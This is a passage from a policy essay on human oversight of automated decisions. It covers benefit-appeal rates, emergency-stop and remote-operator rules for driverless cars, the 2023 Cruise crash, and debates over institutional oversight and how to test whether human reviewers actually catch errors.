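Perfect reviewers would correct only 100 more mistakes, whereas getting half of the wrongly refused claimants to appeal would correct another 1,600. An agency could therefore review appeals very well and still leave most of the people it wrongly refused without their benefits.

Real appeal rates can be about this low. In Medicare Advantage, private insurers provide public health cover to older and disabled Americans, and they often require approval before treatment. KFF, a US health policy research organisation, calculated that the insurers refused about 3.2 million requests for approval in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the refusals, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of those. About 2.8 million refusals went unchallenged, even though a doctor can often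 file the appeal for the patient. Few benefit claimants can rely on similar help.

Claimants also often win appeals over the UK's Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit. In recent years, tribunals have ruled for the claimant in roughly two-thirds of hearings or more. Claimants must ask the department to reconsider before they can go to a tribunal, so they have to persist through two stages.

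We can't tell from these success rates how many of the unchallenged refusals were wrong. The 80% in the example is the share of wrongly refused people who win, while published rates cover everyone who appeals. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, and some win because they send documents that were missing the first time. Humans also made many of the original decisions, so the figures are better evidence of how people respond to a refusal than of how often software makes mistakes.

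Some people don't appeal because they don't know there is anything to appeal. Citron describes parents whom computers wrongly identified as owing child support, and who lost in court by default because they received no notice. Others receive a letter they can't understand, or are too ill to deal with it. Someone awarded €80 instead of €200 may not realise that the software made a mistake. As Huq argued, wealthier and better-informed people are more likely to challenge a decision, so later review may work worst for those who most need the money.

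### Helping people who do not appeal

The cheapest remedy is a better refusal letter. Under the ICO's draft, claimants should get an explanation of the particular decision, including the factors behind it, and the decision should come with instructions for challenging it. Software that calculates a claimant's income can easily print the figure and its source in the letter. The agency could also let claimants reply "this is wrong" by text message or phone, and treat that as an appeal. This would help people who have the evidence but lack the confidence to write a formal letter.

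Waiting for a review is less dangerous if benefits continue in the meantime. In SNAP, households that ask for a hearing within the notice period before a cut can generally keep their benefits until the decision. If they lose, they may have to repay the difference, which could deter cautious people with good cases. New applicants have no benefits to continue, so the agency would have to make provisional payments while they waited, and they would face the same risk of debt. Later review is therefore easier to defend for benefit cuts than for refusals of first applications.

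Random re-checks reach people who do not appeal. The ICO says that spot checks cannot replace the right to human intervention, because the claimant has to be able to start the review, but an agency can offer both. Suppose 10% of refused applicants appeal, at the same rate whether or not they qualify. That leaves 90,000 unchallenged refusals, 4,500 of them wrong. A random sample of 2,000 would contain about 100 wrong refusals, and reviewers who caught 80% of them would correct about 80. At 45 minutes a file, the work would take 1,500 hours, less than one caseworker's year.

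Checking the sample corrects only 80 mistakes, but reviewers can also use it to learn why the software goes wrong. If half of the 4,500 mistakes came from counting holiday pay as regular income, the agency could search its records for that error and correct about 2,250 cases, more than five times as many as the appeals did. The search would not find a claimant with an unusual reason for missing a training course, because that refusal would look the same in the records as a correct one.

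## The case for a person who can stop the machine: emergency-stop rules in vehicles

A benefits agency that wrongly refuses someone can pay arrears, but nobody can undo a collision. Human oversight of a driverless car therefore has to work while the car is moving, and its simplest form is a way for a person to stop the car.

People who want someone to be able to stop the car argue that engineers cannot anticipate everything it will meet. A test programme may cover fog, cyclists and roadworks but not a power line lying across the street. Stopping is also easier than driving. A passenger who smells burning, or sees that the road ahead has flooded, can tell that the car should stop, even without knowing what has gone wrong in the software.

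Software also fails in situations that engineers did anticipate. In a letter to driverless car developers on 8 July 2026, the US vehicle safety regulator, the NHTSA (2026), described "a clear pattern" of their cars interfering with police and other emergency services. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. The regulator's head, Jonathan Morrison, added that such scenes are not rare. A firefighter beside one of these cars would see the problem immediately.

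A person is a useful last defence only if they can notice what the software has missed. A passenger looking out of the window may well do so, but a remote employee watching through the car's own cameras can see only what those cameras show, so the employee and the software may miss the same pedestrian.

The other argument is that passengers need control over when they get out. Without a way to stop the car, they have to stay in it until the journey ends. Someone who feels ill, or whose fellow passenger has become threatening, may need to stop even when the car is driving perfectly, so better software would not remove that need.

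### Drivers and passengers

The driver of a level 3 car has the most direct power to intervene. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, which lets a car drive itself on motorways and similar roads while the driver remains available. The driver overrides the system by braking harder than it does or by steering with more than a set force, which rules out an accidental knock. However, the system may reduce or suppress the driver's input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision, evidently because an override can itself be dangerous.

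A broader UN rule may soon apply to automated driving in general. The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted draft Regulation 185 on 24 June 2026. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) notified the governments that belong to the underlying treaty and gave them six months to object. The regulation will enter into force unless more than a fifth of them object by about 30 January 2027.

The UN rules separate systems that need a person to take over on request from those that do not, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT. The first kind must check that the person is ready before handing over control, and must stop the car safely if nobody responds. The rules leave much of the detail to manufacturers. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records that Japan's representative told the forum the drafts rely more on a company's safety management,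 its documented safety case and monitoring after launch than on fixed pass-or-fail tests. So a manufacturer will largely have to persuade an approval authority that its arrangements for stopping are safe.

A fully driverless car has no driver to override it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the approval rules for these vehicles, therefore requires a way for passengers to request a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings the car to a stop in a safe condition (Annex II, section 6). In an emergency, automatic doors must unlock once it is safe, and passengers must be able to get out of a stationary car through a door or an emergency exit.

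The passenger can only request a stop, because the driving system still chooses where and how to stop. Someone who presses the control in a tunnel may have to wait until the car reaches the far end. The control is therefore very different from the red button that cuts power to a factory machine, and from the plain "stop button" in the European Commission's 2020 White Paper.

If the manufacturer's safety plan includes a remote operator, passengers must also be able to call that person by audiovisual link. The car must have cameras that show the operator the cabin and the surroundings, and the operator must be able to open a powered door remotely. These requirements do not apply to a car designed to run without a remote operator. A passenger who had a medical emergency in such a car could request a stop, but the regulation would not guarantee that they could talk to anyone.

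The United States, by contrast, is allowing cars without controls that its older standards were written to expect. On 30 July 2026, the regulator, NHTSA, let Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, commercially deploy cars that have no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* gives the limit as 2,500 vehicles a year for two years. The exemption covers parts of eight safety standards, including those on brakes, windscreen wipers and rear visibility. In its formal notice, NHTSA (2026) reasoned that the car would be at least as safe overall as one that met every standard.

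Other driverless cars may also lose the brake pedal. In June 2026 the regulator proposed dropping the requirement for one in vehicles designed to operate only without a human driver, Transport Topics reported. All other cars would still need one. The proposal was still pending when Zoox received its exemption. Tesla had not applied for an exemption for the Cybercab, its own car without a wheel or pedals, and Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) reported that the company was counting on changes to the rules instead.

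Peter Kurdock of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, objected that Zoox had offered promises without data to back them, according to ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026). Morrison answered that the people who wrote standards from the 1970s to the 1990s could not have imagined a car that drives itself. Morrison has a point about the pedal, because only someone in the driver's seat could ever reach it. People in the back of a taxi lose nothing when it is removed, and a working stop request matters more to them.

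### Operators who may request a stop but not drive

The EU regulation also provides for on-board and remote operators. An on-board operator may ask the system to start a minimal risk manoeuvre, confirm a manoeuvre that the system proposes while the car is stationary, or change the route. A remote intervention operator may do the same if it is safe. Neither may drive, and the system must keep performing the driving task throughout.

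The regulation also lets operators deactivate the system, which is hard to reconcile with the system continuing to drive. Presumably they have to wait until the car has stopped. The same rule already applies to cars with both a driver's seat and a fully automated mode, which may switch between manual and fully automated driving only when stopped.

It makes sense to give an operator so little power, because remote steering would depend on a video link that might lag or fail, whereas a request to stop still works if the picture freezes a moment later. But the operator can do little for a car that has stopped in a bad place. After a minimal risk manoeuvre, the operator may ask the car to move to a better spot nearby at no more than 6 km/h, a brisk walking pace. The system still does the driving, with whatever functions it has left. If it cannot move the car, someone has to go to the car in person.

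In March 2026 the European Commission amended these rules through *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), mainly for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself. The amendment left the operators' powers unchanged but added tests to show that a person can override or deactivate the parking system, both from outside the car and with the controls inside. After someone intervenes from inside, however, driving continues "according to the declared strategy of the manufacturer", so the manufacturer decides what the override does.

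Since 2021, German road traffic law has allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas, as long as each has a technical supervisor, a remote operator who can deactivate the driving function and approve manoeuvres. For example, if a lorry is blocking the lane and the only way past is across a solid white line, the vehicle stops and proposes the detour, and the supervisor decides whether to allow it. The supervisor does not have to watch the vehicle continuously but must respond to its signals.

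German law also limits the supervisor. If a manoeuvre the supervisor has specified would endanger people, the vehicle must stop instead of carrying it out. Since the supervisor can also stop the vehicle, a mistake by either is less likely to end in a crash. This arrangement works well when a vehicle is stuck, but less well when it is driving towards something its sensors have missed, because it will not send the supervisor a signal.

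### Proposals for a safety operator aboard

Some lawmakers and trade unions want a trained person in the vehicle who can take over driving. California's legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required a human safety operator in autonomous vehicles weighing more than 10,000 pounds, which includes most lorries. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. In 2025, city councillors in Boston considered a similar rule for autonomous vehicles of any size.

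The Teamsters, a union that represents many American lorry drivers, campaigned for these measures. Its safety argument is that a software failure at motorway speed could kill many people, because a loaded lorry can weigh 80,000 pounds, and that a person in the cab can respond to a burst tyre without waiting for a connection. Drivers also do work that driving software does not, such as checking that a load is secure and setting out warning triangles after a breakdown.

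The union also wants to protect its members' jobs. That is a legitimate aim, but it would justify keeping someone in the cab even if tests showed the person made no difference to safety. To address this, the 2023 bill called for the state to report on both safety and employment before lawmakers lifted the requirement. Newsom replied that state regulators already had enough authority over the technology.

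The safety argument depends on the person staying alert. A lorry driver who has watched the software drive for 300 miles without a mistake may not be looking at the road when it fails. How quickly people can take over is disputed. The argument is stronger for events a person would notice without watching the road, such as smoke in the cab or a heavy bump.

California now requires a safety driver only in the first phase of testing autonomous vehicles. Under rules the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted on 28 April 2026, a company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to run a commercial service (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Each testing phase must cover at least 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones.

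An American motorist drives about 50,000 miles in four years. Testing on that scale can expose common faults but will include few of the rare situations that are the best reason for having a person aboard. The company must also submit a safety case covering its hardware, software and operations, so the decision to remove the safety driver does not rest on mileage alone.

### Police, fire crews and regulators

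Police officers stop human drivers by waving, shouting or switching on a blue light. A driverless car has to recognise these signals, or the officer needs another way to control it. In April 2026 the UK proposed guidance on this for draft Regulation 185 (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). A car might have to follow instructions to pull over, give way or move out of the way. If the system cannot respond by itself, the manufacturer could rely on remote staff or let the officer drive the car.

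In California, driverless car companies must give first responders access to a manual override and answer their calls within 30 seconds. Local emergency officials can also close an area to driverless cars electronically, and a company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave and stay out. That deadline applies to the company's instruction, so a car stuck behind a fire engine may take much longer to get away. Emergency crews have complained of driverless cars blocking them.

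These emergency powers took effect on 1 July 2026. On the same day, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), police could begin issuing formal notices when they see a driverless car break a traffic rule. A notice does not stop the car, but the company and the state learn from it about a fault that may affect many other cars.

A regulator can stop a whole fleet. California's DMV can now also limit how many cars a company runs, where, how fast and in what weather. If a company's cars develop a fault in heavy rain, for example, the DMV can keep them off the road when it rains. Previously, it might have had to choose between suspending the company and doing nothing.

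Texas is much more permissive. Under the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807*, a commercial driverless vehicle needs state authorisation but no human driver. The vehicle must be able to reach a minimal risk condition if its driving system fails. The company must also give the state a plan with instructions for emergency crews on how to contact its support staff and move the vehicle off the road. Texas began enforcing the authorisation requirement in late May 2026.

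The Texas DMV can act on dangerous driving only if the vehicle is unsafe and has caused, or is likely to cause, serious bodily injury. The DMV's *Senate Bill 2807 (89R) Law Enforcement Information Sheet* (2026) defines such injury as death, a substantial risk of death, permanent disfigurement or lasting loss of bodily function. A robotaxi that keeps blocking junctions would probably not meet this test unless it held up an ambulance.

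Even then, the department must notify the company and allow it a reasonable period to fix the problem. If it doesn't, the department issues a decision, which the company has ten days to challenge. The department then has ten more days to review it, and the suspension takes effect only at the end. The department must follow these steps even when a car is likely to kill someone, though the same law lets it suspend a company immediately for not keeping its paperwork up to date.

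Under a condition of Zoox's federal exemption, the regulator will issue separate authorisations for how Zoox may operate, and can widen them as the technology matures. This may prove more useful than a power to suspend, because Zoox needs approval for each expansion and the regulator can refuse it without waiting for an injury.

### Stopping in the lane, pulling over or carrying on

All these rules assume that a stationary car is safer than a moving one. This is usually true on a quiet street at 30 km/h but often false on a motorway.

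The EU regulation requires the system to aim for a deceleration of no more than 4 metres per second squared during a minimal risk manoeuvre, unless there has been a severe failure. The stopping distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration. At that limit, a car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) takes about 24 metres and three and a half seconds to stop. At 100 km/h it takes about 96 metres and seven seconds. The stopped car is then an obstacle for everyone behind it, and a lorry driver who comes round a bend at night may have less than 96 metres to react and brake.

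The system must stop the car in "the safest possible place", taking account of the traffic and the road. It has three main ways to do this.

| Response | What the car must still be able to do | Where it suits | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | Brake | Slow streets, or when someone is under or right next to the car | Another vehicle hits it from behind |
| Pull over | Brake, steer and detect what is alongside | Motorways with a hard shoulder, streets with free kerb space | The car hits someone it has not detected |
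| Finish the manoeuvre, then stop | Drive normally for a few more seconds | Junctions, level crossings, tunnels | The fault causes a crash in the meantime |

Safer places to stop are harder for the car to reach. A car whose side sensors have failed cannot change lanes safely, so it may have to stop in its lane even though the hard shoulder would be better. But a car that detects a fault halfway across a level crossing should almost always keep going, because a train cannot swerve and may need a kilometre to stop.

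The EU regulation can prevent some of these dilemmas because it requires the system to anticipate when it is about to leave the conditions it was designed for. A car that cannot drive in heavy rain can then leave the motorway as the weather worsens instead of stopping on it when the rain arrives. The requirement does not help with sudden faults, because the system has no warning of them.

According to AUTOCRYPT, the UN rules call the state of the car once it has stopped a "mitigated risk condition", while EU and Texas law call it a "minimal risk condition". The UN's term is more accurate, because a car that stops in the middle lane of a motorway has reduced one danger but created another.

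### The Cruise crash of October 2023

The best-known example of a harmful safety manoeuvre happened in San Francisco on the night of 2 October 2023. A human-driven car hit a woman crossing a street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard but ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. She survived with severe injuries.

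The taxi was carrying out a minimal risk manoeuvre. Its software had wrongly classified the impact as a side collision. Cruise had programmed its cars to move out of traffic after a side collision, which is reasonable when another car has scraped the door. One of the taxi's cameras showed the woman's feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop, but the software did not identify them as part of a person.

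Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated the crash for Cruise, concluded that an attentive human driver would have known there had been some kind of impact and would not have driven on without checking. This is good evidence for having a safety operator aboard. The operator would only have had to feel the impact and keep the car where it was, even if they had reacted too slowly to avoid the impact itself.

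The crash is much weaker evidence for a passenger's stop button or a remote operator. The taxi had no passengers to press a button, and the dragging lasted only seconds, so a remote employee would have had to understand the scene almost immediately. Even then, the employee might not have helped, because under rules like the EU's, the operator's request would have started a minimal risk manoeuvre, which the taxi was already performing.

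The EU regulation requires the system to aim to stop the car after a crash and to carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre. It does not specifically require the car to stay still when someone may be underneath. A general rule gives the protection of human life the highest priority, so a car that dragged a pedestrian would hardly comply with the regulation as a whole. But software can only follow that rule for people it has detected. The car may drive normally again only after a person or the system's own checks confirm that it is in a safe state.

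California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, 22 days after the crash. In November Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed their software so that they would remain stationary after a similar collision. The suspension came too late to help the injured woman, but it kept the same fault from hurting anyone else in California while Cruise repaired it.

### When a stop button adds to the danger

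Opponents of stop buttons argue that people will mostly press them when nothing is wrong. Passengers may be nervous, drunk or curious, and each unnecessary stop puts everyone in the car at risk of being hit from behind. The strength of this objection depends on what the button does.

Suppose, using invented figures, that passengers of a robotaxi fleet press the emergency-stop button 1,000 times in a year, and that stopping prevents a crash in five of those cases. If the button makes the car stop immediately in its lane, and one in 100 of the other stops leads to a collision, the button causes about ten crashes to prevent five. If it makes the car pull over instead, and only one in 1,000 of the other stops leads to a collision, it causes about one crash. Pulling over takes longer and may come too late in one or two of the five dangerous cases, but the button still prevents more crashes than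 it causes. If it prevents all five, it is worth having as long as fewer than about one in 200 unnecessary stops ends in a collision.

The EU's AI Act partly meets the objection by requiring that a system come to a halt in a "safe state". That requirement does not apply directly to cars, but the EU's vehicle rules similarly let people request a safe stop and leave the system to find the place. A curious passenger who presses the button on a motorway should end up on the hard shoulder or at the next exit.

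This solution works badly if the system's perception is at fault. The person presses the button because they no longer trust the software, but the same software then decides where it is safe to stop. If it has failed to detect a cyclist beside the car, a passenger who sees the cyclist and presses the button could cause the car to pull over into them.

One remedy would be a second command that only brakes and holds the car still, using hardware separate from the main driving system. Manufacturers could restrict it to low speeds, where a sudden stop does little harm, and keep the ordinary request for motorways. At the 7.7 miles per hour that the Cruise taxi reached, a car braking at 4 metres per second squared stops within about 1.5 metres.

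## The case for relying on tested systems and institutions instead of individual overseers

A passenger who presses a robotaxi's stop control still relies on its software to find somewhere safe to stop, and a caseworker who reviews a refusal of benefits still relies on records that software selected. Some people conclude that it is better to show that a system is safe before anyone uses it than to hope an overseer will catch its mistakes. They include critics of government algorithms, who think human review makes it too easy for agencies to adopt bad software, and technology companies, which worry that a reviewer may worsen the results of good software.

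### How a human reviewer can make bad software acceptable

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies call for, because they accept wrong outputs and override correct ones.

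The article's more original argument is that when lawmakers assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, an agency can promote its software as better than human judgment and, when critics find faults, answer that a human has the last word. Austria's public employment service praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that helps decide what support job seekers get, but also described it as a mere "second opinion".

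Green finds the same contradiction in *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult software that predicts reoffending, as long as it did not determine the sentence. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score that is never allowed to change a sentence cannot improve sentencing, so there is no reason to use it. A benefits agency that buys a scoring tool and tells caseworkers not to rely on it has the same problem.

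Green thinks officials should improve or stop using software that they trust only when staff override it often. Green would oppose uses considered unjust in themselves, such as police facial recognition, even if the reviewers were perfect, because their review would only make those uses easier to defend.

### Justification by the agency, approval by the public

Green proposes "institutional oversight" in two stages. In the first, an agency must publish a report showing that the software is suitable for the decision. Green would ban some uses. For the rest, suitability depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the software is. Software is trustworthy if it has passed rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness on that task and outsiders can inspect its code and training data. The standard is stricter for decisions with higher stakes.

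| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy software | Software decides all or most cases | People decide, with software only where research shows it helps |
| Untrustworthy software | People decide, with software only where research shows it helps | People decide alone |

Checking a claimant's income against a limit takes little discretion, but deciding whether someone had good cause to leave a training course takes a lot. Green's scheme could therefore let software refuse a claim because of income, which the European Commission's 2020 example would not allow. But the tests would have to cover the records as well as the calculation, because the holiday-pay mistake in the warehouse worker's case came from the tax record.

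If the agency wants people and software to work together, it must also show that the combination improves decisions. Green suggests laboratory experiments, starting with members of the public because those experiments are quick and cheap, then moving to the staff who will use the software. After launch, the agency would monitor how staff respond to the software, for example whether they override it more often for one racial group. Until the agency has such evidence, everyone should assume that human review does not work.

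In the second stage, the public or an elected body decides whether to approve the plan. For local government, Green's model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology. They must publish a report on the technology, which the council discusses at an open meeting before voting. For state and federal agencies, Green suggests a version of the American notice-and-comment procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, invites comments and explains how it took them into account. This is closer to consultation than approval, because the agency still makes the final decision.

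Public approval makes it harder for an agency's leaders to blame a caseworker for software the leaders chose. It protects claimants less if most voters want a harsh system. It also doesn't help someone whom an approved system wrongly refuses, so the agency would still need a way to correct individual decisions. Green does not propose letting algorithms run without people.

### Google's doubts about the human fail-safe

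Google's *Perspectives on Issues in AI Governance* (2019) argues that in many instances it is "a fallacy" to think that a person overseeing an AI system's recommendations provides a fail-safe. Organisations can seldom check every output, so reviewers see only those the system marks as uncertain and miss the errors it makes with high confidence. The warehouse worker's claim is an example, since nothing in the tax record would have led the software to mark the figure as uncertain. A rule that sends every refusal to a caseworker avoids this problem but takes far more staff time.

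Google wants regulators to compare AI with the process it would replace, and to count the harm of not using it. If caseworkers wrongly refuse 5% of eligible claimants and software would wrongly refuse 3%, insisting on caseworkers would deny benefits to two more of every 100 eligible claimants. The agency would first have to measure how often its caseworkers are wrong. It would also have to compare error rates for different groups, because software could make fewer mistakes overall but many more about people with irregular earnings.

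The paper also says that consumers should always be able to avoid dealing with an AI system, but that an organisation which turns one off may harm others. It therefore recommends that organisations plan a backup and an approval process in advance, and consult those affected. This makes sense for software that pays benefits to thousands of people, but it cannot apply to a passenger who wants to get out of a robotaxi, because the passenger has no time to ask for approval.

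Google concedes that people should always be meaningfully involved in judgments of criminality and some life-altering medical decisions. It also advises companies to have a person review any AI recommendation to reduce an existing customer's service. Google's own system for cooling data centres switches to a neutral state if the AI breaks a safety limit, and staff can always override it.

Green and Google disagree most about who should have to be convinced before a system is used. Google, which sells AI, favours self-regulation in most cases. It would let most companies certify the safety of their own systems, and authorities could request documents and carry out checks if concerns arose later. Green would require a government agency to persuade the public before it could use the software.

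### Design limits and safety cases

Design limits, such as the European Commission's low-visibility rule for driverless cars, can replace some of an overseer's work. To apply that rule, engineers need to know how far ahead the car's sensors must reach.

The car must be able to stop within the distance at which it can detect an obstacle. If it travels at *v* metres per second, takes *t* seconds to react and brakes at *a* metres per second squared, it needs *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) metres. A car that reacts in half a second, brakes at 4 metres per second squared and can detect obstacles 60 metres ahead can drive at up to 20 metres per second, or 72 km/h. If fog reduces that distance to 30 metres, the limit falls to about 49 km/h. The car could therefore slow down as the fog thickens, and leave the road only when it would have to drive dangerously slowly.

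A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular conditions. It starts with a main claim, such as "the car will not hit stationary objects in fog", and breaks this down into smaller claims that engineers can test:

- The sensors detect a person in dark clothing at 60 metres in fog of a given density.
- The car measures the visibility correctly.
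- The brakes achieve the assumed deceleration on a wet road.
- The car can slow down or stop without being hit from behind.

If one of these claims is false, the main claim may be false too. The second is probably the hardest to prove, because a sensor that misses objects in fog may also fail to detect how thick the fog is. A good safety case would include evidence from a separate fog sensor or from tests with deliberately impaired cameras.

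The fog rule applies at every moment, whereas a safety operator can get tired. But it covers only a hazard that engineers thought of, and a safety case can be badly wrong if its writers assume from the start that the system is safe. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case should have identified the danger, but the people preparing it had assumed the Nimrod was safe. Independent assessors are therefore important, which counts against relying on companies to certify themselves.

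A benefits agency could make a similar case that its software wrongly refuses very few people. Suppose experts recheck a random sample of 300 refusals and find no mistakes. Statisticians' "rule of three" divides three by the sample size, so the agency could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its refusals are wrong. If it refuses 100,000 claims a year, that could still mean nearly 1,000 mistakes. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, experts would have to recheck 3,000 refusals without finding a mistake, which would take 2,250 hours at 45 minutes each.

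Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, argue that general-purpose AI, such as the models behind chatbots, undermines both testing and human review. Writing mainly about policing, they point out that a risk score can be right or wrong, but a summary may contain only true statements and still mislead by leaving something out. Testers have no agreed standard for judging summaries, and a reviewer must read the whole file to check one properly, which is the work the summary was meant to save. They prefer narrow tools where available, and want police forces to pause operational use of general-purpose AI until researchers can evaluate it for specific tasks. They also call for an independent body with regulatory authority.

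Relins and Birks' argument is strong for a chatbot that summarises a disability claimant's medical history, but weaker for one that only copies the income from a payslip, because an agency can test the second chatbot on thousands of payslips. They would treat both as general-purpose AI, which seems too strict for a task with a known correct answer.

### Repairing the overseer's job

Researchers who want to keep human oversight accept much of this criticism but think better jobs and tools could fix many of the faults. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that overseers are effective if they meet four conditions. The EDPS adopts these in its 2025 paper but calls one of them "agency" instead of "self-control". The table applies the conditions to two jobs.

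| Condition | Caseworker reviewing refusals | Remote employee watching robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| Power to intervene | Can approve a claim the software would refuse | Has a stop command that reaches the car in time |
| Access to information | Sees the payslip as well as the calculated income | Sees the surroundings and knows how the car will respond |
| Agency, or self-control | Is alert and free to act on a doubt | Can stay attentive through hours without incident |
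| Fitting intentions | Wants the decision to be right, not just finished | Wants to prevent harm even if a stop delays the service |

Managers can undermine these conditions without meaning to. Requiring a caseworker to write a report after every override may encourage careful thought, but it may also deter the caseworker from overriding at all. A target for files closed gives the caseworker a reason not to look for mistakes. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that more satisfying work could improve overseers' intentions, but concedes that designers may not be able to stop people with bad intentions.

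Sterz and colleagues respond to Green by citing studies in which operators did find automated systems' errors. They also describe using conformal prediction to divide the work between software and people. The software produces a set of possible answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. It decides when the set has only one answer, and a person chooses when there are several. On some tasks this produced more accurate decisions than letting people choose from every option. It does not fully meet Google's objection, because some of the single answers will be wrong and nobody will review them.

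The EDPS recommends giving staff enough time, protecting them from punishment for overriding the system, and showing them examples of its failures during training. It also suggests having two people review important decisions. If each independently misses 40% of errors, only 16% will get past both. The real figure is likely to be higher, because two caseworkers looking at the same misleading screen tend to make the same mistake. They should at least work without seeing each other's answers.

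Other recommendations concern the institution rather than the reviewer. The EDPS wants regular external audits, and describes Johann Laux's proposal for "institutionalised distrust", which assumes that overseers may be biased or mistaken. Organisations would have to justify using a system, rotate the people who supervise it and publish the results of tests of their oversight. People harmed by a decision could go to court. Most of these measures would fit easily into Green's scheme.

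Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, move even closer to Green by treating human oversight as one layer of risk management. One person may correct individual outputs, while developers look for patterns across many cases and compliance officers enforce the rules. In a benefits office, a caseworker would correct the warehouse worker's income, and a developer who saw the same correction 50 times would change how the software handles holiday pay. Gaube and colleagues accept that oversight can fail easily, add errors of its own and create an illusion of control. Green accepts that research may improve oversight, and says one promising method is to ask people for a preliminary decision before they see the software's answer.

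### The different jobs of a human in the loop

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the American law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price point out that a person overseeing an automated system may serve purposes other than correcting mistakes, the purpose that much of this dispute assumes. The person may be there to take over in an emergency, give reasons for a decision, protect the dignity of those affected, slow the process down, help people use the system or bear responsibility for its results. The main purpose may also be to preserve a job, which is one of the Teamsters' aims in campaigning for safety operators in lorries.

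Evidence that people are poor at correcting algorithms doesn't show that they are poor at these jobs, which call for different skills. A caseworker who rarely finds an error may still be good at explaining a refusal and helping the claimant find the right evidence. An attendant in a driverless bus could help a passenger in a wheelchair without being able to drive.

The jobs can also conflict. Slowing down decisions may give a caseworker time to think, but it leaves eligible claimants waiting for money. Crootof, Kaminski and Price warn, in a passage quoted by the EDPS, that combining people and machines can produce the worst of both, with people slowing the machine down and the machine's inflexibility making it harder for people to judge individual cases. Lawmakers should therefore specify which job they want reviewers to do. Otherwise, an agency whose reviewers catch no mistakes can claim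 that they were there for another purpose.

### Testing whether overseers work

The EU's AI Act requires effective oversight of high-risk systems but does not specify how to measure it. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) contrasts this requirement with Article 22 of the GDPR, whose wording focuses mainly on whether a human took part. A person who monitors a system and can intervene may offer more protection than one who signs every decision without reading it.

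Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways of checking human oversight. An auditor could use a checklist, asking whether staff have had training or whether there is a stop button. Researchers could instead have overseers monitor the system for a set period, and record whether the overseers notice its errors and override them correctly.

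Checklists take little effort and can reveal obvious gaps. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), for instance, includes questions about whether more than one person oversees each case and whether staff can correct the system's output. An employer could truthfully answer yes to both without knowing whether anyone ever catches a mistake.

The Act's treatment of automation bias has a similar weakness. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that providers must enable overseers to remain aware of the bias, but the bias occurs at the organisation using the system, where managers set the workload. A caseworker who knows about automation bias may still give in to it with 60 files to finish by Friday. Laux and Ruschemeier want the Act's technical standards to refer to current research on the bias and to hold both providers and deployers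 accountable.

*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends checking how often and why reviewers correct outputs, and how long they take, but warns that a high correction rate does not prove that oversight is good. Auditors also need to know how many of the corrections were right.

Suppose reviewers catch 60% of the software's errors but wrongly override 5% of its correct outputs. At these invented rates, the value of their work depends on how often the software is wrong.

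| Software's errors in 1,000 files | Errors caught | False overrides | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 45 | 85 |
| 20 | 12 | 49 | 57 |

The reviewers who improve the weaker system also make the better one worse. In general, review reduces the total number of errors only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*, where *e* is the software's error rate, *c* the share of errors that reviewers catch and *f* the share of correct outputs they override. Reviewers might override the software less often once they learned that it was better. The formula also gives wrong refusals and wrong grants equal weight.

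A realistic test of human oversight is hard to arrange. People who know that half the files contain mistakes will probably look harder than they would at work, where mistakes may be rare. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most studies of oversight use artificial tasks or are largely conceptual, and that research has therefore lost touch with practice.

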